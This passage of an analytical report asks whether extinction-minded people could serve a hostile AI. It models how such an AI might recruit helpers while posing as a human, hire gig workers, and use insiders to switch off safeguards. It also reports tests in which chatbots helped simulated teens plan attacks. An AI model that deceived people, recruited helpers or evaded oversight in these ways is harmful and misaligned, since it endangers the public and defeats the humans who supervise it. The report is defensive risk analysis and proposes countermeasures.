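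Yet the same chatbot also seems to have helped end the attack. Chail told police that he gave up because he remembered it saying that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted this. The chatbot had both encouraged him and held him back within a month, so it was not steering him towards any goal. A chatbot with a goal might have been far more dangerous, because Chail was slow to stop trusting the one he used. When he asked whether it loved him only because of its programming, it replied that it was a robot "through and through". The next day it told him their love was real, and he went on believing that they would meet after death.

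Chail was not an extinctionist. He wanted to avenge injustice and dreamed of replacing old empires with a new one. The judge found that he had become psychotic by the time of the attack but was still significantly responsible for it, because he had formed the plan while well. He received nine years in prison and a further five under supervision after release (Lee, 2023, *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*).

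Newer chatbots have not reliably discouraged violence either. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, tested ten of them, including Replika, with CNN. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, bombings of religious buildings and assassinations, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, which takes its title from one chatbot's message to a tester, reports that on average the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged the user in only 12 per cent of cases.

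The averages hide large differences. ASIS reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Claude also discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its responses. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged the user only about 5 per cent of the time:

$$\frac{10 \times 12 - 76}{9} \approx 4.9\%$$

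These tests measured whether a chatbot would go along with a user's plan. As far as the published results show, no chatbot proposed the attack or supplied a cause to attack for, and some of what they provided may have been easy to find with a search engine. The same is true of the AI chat program that Bartkus used in Palm Springs. In all these cases a person was using the AI, whereas recruitment would require the AI to use a person.

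Experiments on persuasion come closer to that. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to argue with plenty of facts, made it considerably more persuasive, whereas tailoring the message to the individual added little. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But the study measured persuasion by changes in how much participants agreed with positions on ordinary political issues. Someone who shifts ten points on a question about taxes has not agreed to break the law, let alone to help end humanity, and no ethical experiment could test whether a chatbot can persuade someone to do that.

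People in a delusional state may be more open to influence. *Delusions by Design?* (Morrin and colleagues, 2025) concluded that chatbots can mirror, validate or amplify delusional and grandiose ideas, particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis. It could not determine whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it had at the time.

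Very few people who develop delusions while using a chatbot would be dangerous, and many would have become ill without one. A delusion is also hard for anyone else to direct. A user who comes to believe that an AI has chosen them for a mission may act on a version of it that the AI never suggested, as Chail's confused mix of angels, *Star Wars* and colonial history illustrates. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed to a steadier kind of influence in 2023, when hundreds of thousands of people were already paying for chatbots marketed as friends and lovers. A system that had gained someone's trust in this way would know a great deal about them and could gradually ask for favours.

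### Why a recruiter would lie

A hostile AI would put itself in danger each time it told somebody the truth. If each person it approaches has a chance $h$ of agreeing to help and a chance $r$ of reporting it in a way that makes someone act, the chance that it gains a helper before it is exposed is

$$P = \frac{h}{h+r}$$

If one member of an efilist forum in 1,000 would agree to help a hostile AI and one in 100 would make an effective report, the AI would have a 9 per cent chance of finding an ally before being effectively reported. If it read years of posts and narrowed the list until one person in 20 would agree, the chance would rise to 83 per cent, assuming the reporting rate stayed the same. These figures are invented, but they show that the AI's success would depend on how well it chose people to approach. Choosing well would be difficult, since plenty of people in such forums say extreme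 things they don't mean. But effective reports might be very rare, because a police officer who heard that an AI on Reddit was seeking volunteers to exterminate humanity would probably assume it was a joke.

The AI could avoid most of this danger by posing as a human. Adults in the 764 network already draw children into violence under usernames, and a program could do the same. It might pretend to be a fellow believer when recruiting an extinctionist. The recruit would then know that the purpose was to end humanity but not that an AI was behind it. Such a person would be an unusual dupe, because learning the truth might not make them stop.

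An AI posing as a person has one reason to eventually admit that it is an AI. Its helper may ask to meet, as Park and Bartkus did, and each excuse would make the story harder to believe. The AI might therefore confess once the helper was committed, and the helper could then become a knowing ally. Recruitment in stages like this is plausible, but no AI is known to have attempted it for a hostile purpose.

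### Comparing the routes

In the formula set out at the start, $c$ is the share of willing people who would come into contact with a hostile AI. For people who themselves give an AI the goal of ending humanity, $c$ is close to one if they can get a capable model. This is the most likely route, and governments and companies would have to deal with it even if no AI system were hostile until someone instructed it to be. Most of the danger is therefore misuse.

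For volunteers, $c$ is close to zero and will stay there unless a hostile system survives in the open long enough for people to learn how to reach it. In that case, humanity would probably have more urgent worries about the system than whether it could find allies.

If the AI looks for extinctionists, $c$ depends far more on the AI's abilities than on the extinctionists, and it could be high. A hostile system might not have to search. If extinctionists are as likely as other adults to use ChatGPT, between 400 and 13,000 of the 3,000 to 100,000 people committed to the idea worldwide were already weekly users in late 2025. A popular model that turned hostile would already be talking to them, though its copies would have to coordinate without the developer noticing. The abilities it would need, such as researching people, inventing identities and keeping a lonely person's trust, have all appeared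 in some form, but not yet together in a system with the goal of ending humanity.

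## What such people could contribute to a hostile AI

Nearly any adult can carry a box, sign a contract or open a bank account, so a hostile AI would gain from recruiting a willing extinctionist only for tasks it could not trick or hire someone else to do.

| What a hostile AI might lack | What known extinctionists have had | Who or what else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | One or two people at a time | Paid workers |
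| Legal identity, such as a name for a lease or a bank account | Their own names | People paid to open accounts or pose as someone else |
| Money | Enough for a small attack | Fraud, theft or paid work |
| Access to a laboratory or data centre | None publicly known | Employees it bribed, deceived or threatened |
| Political cover, meaning people who would argue for leaving it running | Almost none | Businesses that rely on it and users attached to it |

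Bartkus had a car, a garage and one collaborator who allegedly bought supplies. The peaceful movements have websites and mailing lists. Extinctionists would be worst at providing political cover. If people were arguing over whether to switch a system off, an endorsement of the system from a group that wants humanity to end would help those who wanted to switch it off.

### Attack, sabotage and side effects

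Kallenborn and Ackerman, who named the ideologies most likely to call for the world's destruction, also describe three ways believers could bring it about.

In an existential attack, terrorists cause the catastrophe themselves or provoke others into causing it. To kill billions of people, a small group would need a weapon beyond anything terrorists have made, or control over weapons that belong to states. Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered disease is the only existing kind of weapon that terrorists could plausibly produce on that scale by themselves, and they note that experts disagree about whether anyone could. A group that tried to provoke a nuclear war wouldn't have to make a weapon, but political and military leaders would have to react exactly as it hoped, during a crisis it could not arrange.

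An existential spoiler is an attack that causes no catastrophe itself but sabotages the measures that would have prevented one. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a sympathiser inside NASA who wrecks the mission to deflect it. Such sabotage might need only a few people and ordinary skills, but it would rarely matter, because it works only when a disaster is already on its way and there is no time to repair the damage. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, governments could hold another a few weeks later. Kallenborn and Ackerman also count removing the safeguards on a superintelligence as a spoiler in their article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative.

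The third pathway is systemic harm, a side effect the terrorists may not have intended. A large attack could absorb a government's money and attention while another danger grew. In its hurry to catch the attackers, a government might also remove the safeguards from a superintelligence. Attackers could cause this just as easily whether they hated AI or wanted it to win.

A hostile AI would change the odds for spoilers more than for the other two pathways. The chance that an act of sabotage leads to catastrophe is

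$$P = d \times b \times s$$

where $d$ is the chance that a disaster is already under way, $b$ the chance that nobody can restore the protection in time, and $s$ the chance that the sabotage works. Suppose $s$ is one in two, $b$ one in ten and $d$ one in 1,000. Then $P$ is one in 20,000. If a hostile AI is already attacking, $d$ is close to one and $P$ rises to about one in 20. These figures are invented, but the rise comes entirely from timing. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a saboteur may need scientific knowledge to recognise the right moment, and an AI could simply tell them. Defenders can still lower $b$ by keeping backups, which the two researchers recommend for any protection that humanity can't afford to lose.

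### Superintelligence as a weapon

In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman treated superintelligence mainly as another weapon that terrorists might build or acquire. They rated the risk as "currently zero" because nobody had created a superintelligence. They thought the later risk would depend on what building one required. Most terrorists would be unable to build one if it took a huge data centre and rare skills, but not if it took only a laptop and a connection to the cloud. They expected safety standards to do little good, because terrorists would ignore them.

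As of December 2026, nobody has announced a superintelligence. Developers train the strongest models in data centres but release others that anyone can download, so the choice between data centre and laptop has proved too simple. AI agents have also begun to do harm that nobody asked for, such as breaking into Hugging Face.

In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman rated direct attack as demanding because the terrorists would have to supply the expertise. Their argument is weaker if the AI supplies the expertise and recruits the people, who might then need only to follow instructions.

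### Aum Shinrikyo as the upper bound

No group with an apocalyptic aim has had more to offer than Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put its membership at 40,000 to 60,000 worldwide and its assets at more than $1 billion. The cult had recruited scientists in Japan and Russia and had members in the Japanese police, the armed forces and industry. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, drew his closest aides from doctors, lawyers and scientists trained at Japan's top universities, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

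Aum killed 27 people in more than a dozen attacks. Its chemical weapons caused many of those deaths and injured thousands. Its biological weapons, which it worked on intermittently from 1990, are not known to have harmed anyone. Some members accidentally exposed themselves to what the group had made and did not get sick.

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with imprisoned members to explain why the group's biological programme failed. The man in charge had trained in a neighbouring scientific field and lacked the practical knowledge that comes only from doing such work. The leadership quickly lost interest in projects and pursued fantasies, sending members to an archive in Serbia to read about machines that would cause earthquakes. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

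The cult had 40,000 or more members, but they contributed less than might be expected of so large a group. About a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out the crimes. Although the cult was devoted to the apocalypse, it relied largely on deceived members, who staffed the production sites, often without knowing what they were making.

Bleek warns against generalising from such an unusual case, and notes that a later group might be less inept. Aum assembled more resources than any other group of such believers, but a group with better direction could achieve more than Aum did. A capable AI could have supplied the patience and much of the scientific judgement that Asahara lacked. It could not have supplied people with hands-on experience, and such people would have been useful to it whatever they believed. Known extinctionists have had far fewer resources than Aum, and never a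 laboratory or substantial funds.

### People for hire

AI agents can look for human labour on RentAHuman, a website that Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes how agents post errands, such as making deliveries, taking photographs or attending an event, and people apply to do them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups, nearly eight times the highest estimate given earlier for people committed to human extinction.

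Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly listed on 20 February. The median price was $25 per worker. Ninety-nine, or 32.7 per cent, arrived through channels meant for software. This doesn't prove that an AI acted alone, because a person can use the same channels, and JURIST notes that an agent usually works for a company or developer. Still, one account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which is too fast for someone typing each one.

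Several of the tasks would provide things that a hostile AI might lack. One was to hand a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Others were to open online accounts in bulk, or to telephone an organisation and report the answers to a computer program. Four involved representing another person professionally, for example in job interviews. The site labelled 300 of the 303 task posters "human", including every one that had used a software channel, so workers had no reliable way of knowing who or what employed them.

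Mehta and Deshkumar found that employers in this market had filled almost none of the advertised places. A reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Many people were willing to work, with the typical task drawing 29 applications, but too few employers would actually hire and pay them. The company has since used the site for live projects, including a laundromat that an AI manages, according to its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that other researchers need to repeat the measurements on other platforms before anyone generalises about abuse.

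Simple checks would catch crude misuse. Mehta and Deshkumar applied seven screening rules to the tasks and flagged 52, only one of which was harmless. A careful employer could evade such rules by dividing a harmful plan into errands that each look innocent, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for filters that check tasks in combination. There is no public evidence that an AI hostile to humanity has used the site. If one did, it would have no reason to prefer workers who wanted humanity to end.

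### What conviction adds and what it costs

Some tasks are hard to disguise as ordinary errands. A paid worker would probably refuse a task once its purpose became obvious, or if it seemed likely to kill them. A believer might accept both the purpose and the risk, as Bartkus accepted his own death. A believer who understood the aim could also improvise when the instructions ran out. If people switched the AI off, it couldn't hire anyone, but a believer could still try to restart it.

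Allies can also keep a secret knowingly, whereas a stranger who notices something odd may mention it to anyone. Suppose a plan takes 100 tasks. If each task given to a stranger has a one in 100 chance of leading to an effective report, and each task given to an ally a one in 1,000 chance, the chances of finishing undetected are

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\% \qquad\qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$$

The ally looks much safer for the AI than strangers, but only if the ally isn't already being watched and doesn't crave an audience. If the chance that surveillance or attention-seeking would expose the plan were above about 60 per cent, the AI would do better with strangers.

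Police attention is less certain than that comparison may suggest. No agency was tracking Bartkus or Park. Aum members committed their first murders in 1989, and a lawyer for the victims told ABC News that police had botched their investigation and failed to connect the cult with its earlier crimes. Bleek recounts that neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

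Aum Shinrikyō collapsed quickly once it drew attention. Police raided its buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested hundreds of people, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the members left. Senior figures began to confess, including Ikuo Hayashi, who had taken part in the attack. An AI could not count on an efilist to stay silent when even a man who had been prepared to commit mass murder for his guru confessed to the police.

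Aum kept its inner circle together partly through shared guilt, since members who had helped with one killing could not safely leave. An AI might keep a helper from leaving in the same way, but the helper would then be acting partly out of fear, and the AI would benefit less from the helper's conviction.

Believers also have their own plans. Asahara's whims derailed his scientists' work, and Bartkus had decided to die, so nobody could have given him a second task. An ecological extinctionist might turn against the AI after learning what it planned to do with the Earth. Hired strangers wouldn't object, because they wouldn't know the plan. For most purposes, then, an AI would gain more from a thousand people working for $25 each than from a dozen extinctionists.

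### The insider

The exception is a sympathiser who already has access to an AI laboratory or a data centre. One such person could matter more than a whole movement outside. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought that if superintelligence required a data centre, a radicalised computer scientist with access to one would become a significant threat, and they wrote that "a terrorist can kill all of humanity without directly harming anyone". An insider might do decisive harm by weakening a safeguard or ignoring a warning.

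Sympathisers in useful positions did surprisingly little to help Aum cause the catastrophe it wanted. The Independent, citing Japanese press reports based on anonymous police sources, described a serving army sergeant who threw a petrol bomb at the cult's own headquarters the day before the subway attack to create a distraction, which a civilian could also have done. Bleek reports that an outside sympathiser, possibly a contact at a university, gave the cult access to biological material, but it was a harmless variety that the cult's scientists almost certainly couldn't make dangerous.

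No extinctionist has been publicly documented using a job at an AI company or data centre to help an AI against humanity. This is only weak reassurance, because a company might dismiss such a person quietly, and no hostile AI is known to have existed for them to help.

Some people in the industry hold opinions that might make them sympathetic to a hostile AI. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay about influential figures who are untroubled by the idea of AI pushing humanity aside, a position it calls "niche". Landymore's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* attributes the essay to David A. Price. Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi quotes, met a man at a workshop who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after AI had surpassed them. She doesn't think this belief is common in the laboratories. These people are successionists, and none of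 these accounts describes sabotage. But a successionist employed at an AI company would be a likelier ally for a hostile AI than most efilists, because successionists hope that AI will survive.

Other insiders fear the opposite. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a man named Coxon left the industry and called the race to build advanced AI a "hubristic gamble", and that two other Anthropic employees then warned of extinction themselves.

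The earlier estimates give a rough idea of how many extinctionists might hold such jobs. Suppose 10,000 people worldwide have enough access to matter. If between one in 10,000 and one in 100 adults sincerely think extinction would be good, then at the same rate between one and 100 of these employees do. If 3,000 of the world's 6 billion adults would use violence to bring it about, there is about a one in 200 chance that even one of the 10,000 would.

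The figure for insiders probably lies between those figures. Most people who hold the opinion would do nothing about it, but an insider might be able to help without violence, so some who could never plant a bomb might be willing to leave a safeguard switched off. AI employees are also not a random sample, since their field attracts successionists. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest looking for insiders who show extreme misanthropy. That would miss a cheerful successionist, or an ordinary employee who had taken a bribe or believed a false story. A rule that no one person can disable a safeguard would protect against all of these insiders.

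## Telling a dangerous person from the holder of an opinion

Nearly everyone who thinks humanity should end will never hurt anyone. Even in the most alarming combination of the earlier estimates, where a few thousand of the 600,000 people who hold the opinion would use violence, about 99 in 100 would not. An assessor who treats the opinion as the warning sign will nearly always be wrong. Official labels are little better, since critics of the NVE category complain that it groups unlike people together. An assessor can learn more from a person's behavior than from their beliefs.

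### Warning behaviours

Threat assessment grew out of the US Secret Service's work on people who attack public figures. An assessor judges whether a particular person who has caused concern is moving towards a planned attack. In 2012 the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and his colleagues proposed eight warning behaviours that suggest the risk is rising quickly.

Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, asked about these behaviours in an online survey of 257 adults, nearly all American, who said they had threatened someone with violence. Of these, 133 said they had later committed or attempted violence. The last two columns give the share of each group that reported each behaviour.

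| Behaviour | What it means | Later violent | Not violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target | 65% | 17% |
| Novel aggression | A first violent act, as a test of one's ability | 62% | 15% |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as like earlier attackers | 62% | 16% |
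| Leakage | Telling a third party about the intention | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Growing desperation that leaves no alternative to violence | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target | 83% | 73% |

Direct threats barely distinguished people who became violent from those who did not. Fixation, the behaviour closest to just holding a strong opinion, was about twice as common among those who became violent, while leakage was more than four times as common. Preparation, bursts of activity and new aggression predicted violence best after allowing for overlap between the behaviours, and each multiplied the odds by roughly three or four.

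These results probably overstate how well the method works. Participants described their own past behaviour, and "violence" could mean as little as a shove. Twenty-four of the 257 claimed to have committed or attempted a homicide, which suggests that some answers were false. The nonviolent participants also reported an average of about two warning behaviours each.

Research on terrorists is more relevant to extinctionists. According to Blue Line's *Preventing single actor extremist attacks*, four of the behaviours were more common among North American attackers than among people who had worried security officials but never attacked: preparation, identification, energy bursts and last resort. Fixation and leakage are not among the four. People who come to the attention of security officials are often preoccupied with a cause and talk about it, so those signs do little to distinguish the attackers.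 Almond and colleagues also cite a finding that terrorist attackers made direct threats less often than the comparison group, so the lack of a threat shouldn't reassure an assessor.

Fixation in the strict sense includes a decline in the person's social life and work. Benatar has written about antinatalism for many years, but as part of his job. Meloy told Justice Trends that in a study of 125 lone-actor terrorists, fixation typically came before identification, when people began to see themselves as soldiers for the cause. A personal crisis can then add urgency. Virginia's criminal justice agency, DCJS, notes that losing a lover or a job often triggers last-resort behaviour.

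In hindsight, Bartkus showed most of these signs. He experimented with explosives, imitated earlier attackers, lost his best friend and hinted at his plan on a suicide forum. But the experiments took place in a garage, and the hint was a few words among many posts by people in despair. Nobody is known to have seen all of this before the attack.

The research is also of limited use here because it concerns people who attack someone themselves. An employee who left a safeguard switched off to help a hostile AI might show no aggression and need almost no preparation. No one could have tested warning signs for that kind of help, because there are no known cases.

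### The screening arithmetic

Suppose 100,000 people read a forum and 10 of them are dangerous. A test identifies 90 per cent of the dangerous readers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It finds nine of the 10, but it also flags about 1,000 harmless people. The share of flagged readers who are dangerous is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990} \approx \frac{9}{1{,}009} \approx 0.9\%$$

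The same problem makes most survey answers in favour of extinction false. It would also waste investigators' time. If checking each person took 20 hours, the 1,009 cases would occupy about ten officers for a year, and one dangerous reader would still go undetected.

No known test is that accurate. If preparing an attack were as common among forum readers as among the surveyed people who had made threats, screening for it would flag seven dangerous readers and about 18,500 harmless ones. Ordinary readers presumably prepare attacks far less often than people who have threatened someone, so the number of false alarms should be much lower, but nobody has measured it.

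A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would still flag eight of the nine dangerous readers but only 10 of the harmless ones. A reviewer who rereads the same posts will tend to repeat the first mistake. Talking to a relative or finding out whether the person has bought anything for an attack is more likely to correct it.

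Starting with people someone is already worried about also helps. If one in 100 of them were dangerous, instead of one in 10,000, nearly half of those flagged by the original test would be dangerous. This is a strong argument for investigating specific reports rather than screening everyone who reads about extinction.

### Support and moderation

False alarms do less harm in suicide prevention than in any other measure, because someone who never meant to hurt anyone may still benefit from an offer of help. The Palm Springs case is some reason to think suicide prevention could also prevent violence, since Bartkus announced his suicide two days before the bombing. But attacks of this kind are too rare for anyone to have shown that counselling prevents them, and treatment is no guarantee. Moreno-Gama had been seeing a psychiatrist for about two months when, according to prosecutors, he attacked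 Altman's home.

Chatbots now provide some of this support. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that ChatGPT directs suicidal users to crisis lines, while human reviewers examine the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. In later internal tests, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 52 per cent in conversations about harming others and 39 per cent in those about suicide and self-harm. These figures don't measure what people did afterwards.

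Mental-health support mainly requires money and trained staff. But if services began treating despair as a sign of extremism, people who expected a counsellor to call the police might stop talking to counsellors.

The evidence for closing forums is weaker. After Reddit banned their forum, efilists had a replacement within a day. A ban can also scatter readers to places where nobody argues with them. Taylor thought objections from fellow activists had helped keep radical environmentalists from killing, and a forum with active moderators can provide some of that restraint. Removing threats and copies of manifestos has fewer drawbacks than removing every discussion of whether life is worth starting.

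### What AI companies tell the police

OpenAI banned the user later accused of the Tumbler Ridge shooting but did not report her, which started a dispute about when a company should call the police. The Decoder reports that in June 2025, after she had described scenarios of gun violence, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. Police allege that eight months later she killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

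O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not reported the account because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time, and it would have reported the account under the new rules. O'Leary also disclosed that the user had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

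OpenAI had a reason for caution about police referrals. It had warned that too many could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm campaigning for the company to disclose what it knew. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company for leaving Tumbler Ridge out of the policy statement it published soon afterwards.

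That statement, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), sets out the procedure. Software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and mental-health experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. If ChatGPT still had the 800 million weekly users it had in late 2025, that would be about one referral for every four million users. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no number of arrests. A twice-yearly safety report, due from early 2027, may fill some of these gaps.

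The public cases ended very differently. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and had noted the places she often went. OpenAI told the FBI, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. In Brazil, authorities held a farmer for 54 days over an alleged plan to kill his son. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

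Anthropic has also reported users. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was the company's chief executive. He later said he was joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), a Florida woman who allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office said she used AI like a diary, and she faces a felony charge. *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (Radar Digital) reports that South Korean police visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters and found no dangerous materials.

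These cases are too few to establish how often reports are right, and neither an empty house nor an arrest proves whether an attack was coming. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published who decides to call the police, how quickly, or by what standard, though he doesn't object to the San Francisco and Florida reports themselves. In San Francisco, the company called on a Tuesday morning about a message from the previous Friday.

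American and Canadian law allow companies to disclose personal information to the authorities in an emergency but don't require it, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). Canada may go further with Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June and which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and set up crisis protocols for self-harm and violence (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed*). In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

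A duty to report would also add to reviewers' workload. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that already cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it receives. A company that risked a penalty for every killer it missed, but none for false alarms, would have reason to send the police far too many reports.

Monitoring by AI companies has a large gap for the danger this report assesses. It misses anyone who uses a downloaded model, and a hostile AI that had escaped its developer's control would not need to contact its helpers through the developer's app.

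### Vetting and police work

Vetting makes more sense for staff who can disable safeguards than for the public, because one insider could do so much harm and far fewer people need checking. Even so, if one of 10,000 such employees were dangerous, the test described above would probably find that person but would also flag about 100 colleagues. Many of them might be researchers who worry about AI and say so, and a company that punished them would lose some of the people most likely to notice a problem. Requiring at least two people to disable a safeguard slows work down, but it doesn't depend on knowing who is dangerous.

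Ordinary police work starts with something specific, such as a threat, a purchase or a worried friend. It worked in New Zealand when a woman reported Keefe's talk of a mass attack, but failed in Japan, where police did not follow up the neighbours' complaint about Aum in time. Park's alleged purchases of an explosive precursor were better evidence of danger than his years of posts about antinatalism. This work takes officers' time, much of it spent on reports that uncover nothing.

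### Acting early without policing opinions

The civil-liberties objection is that people have a right to hold and discuss repugnant opinions, and that surveillance punishes many who have done nothing. A false alarm can bring armed officers to someone's door, or jail a person for weeks before a court clears them. People who know that someone may report their chats may also write less honestly or switch to an unmonitored model, and investigators would then lose the leakage that sometimes gives an attacker away.

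The terrorism scholar who traced grievances about AI to work, government and personal life also says that treating opposition to AI as extremism would probably speed up the violence, because it would convince people that they have no legitimate way to object. A campaigner against a data centre would have some reason to believe that if she were put on a watch list. The scholar wants governments to respond to the complaints through regulation, since many are justified.

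The scholar has not tested this argument, but it is plausible. It applies less well to extinctionists, because no regulation could satisfy an efilist. Even so, Bartkus complained at length about censorship, and suppressing peaceful antinatalists would give others like him the same complaint.

Those who favour early intervention answer that waiting for a clear plan can lead to deaths. Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI on this after Tumbler Ridge, and the company has conceded that its old threshold was too high. They can also point out that early intervention need not mean an arrest. OpenAI planned to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify if they seemed to need support. If the concern proves mistaken, a call from a friend does much less damage than a police raid.

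The reply is convincing when the trigger is behaviour. Almond and colleagues suggest managing a threat more strictly as the number of warning behaviours grows, but caution that nonviolent people also show some of them. By that standard, a forum member who argues for the red button needs no response, one who also seems desperate needs help, and one who is gathering materials needs a visit from the police. An attacker who prepared alone and told nobody would still go undetected. Watching every forum would add thousands of names to the list without making that attacker easier to identify.
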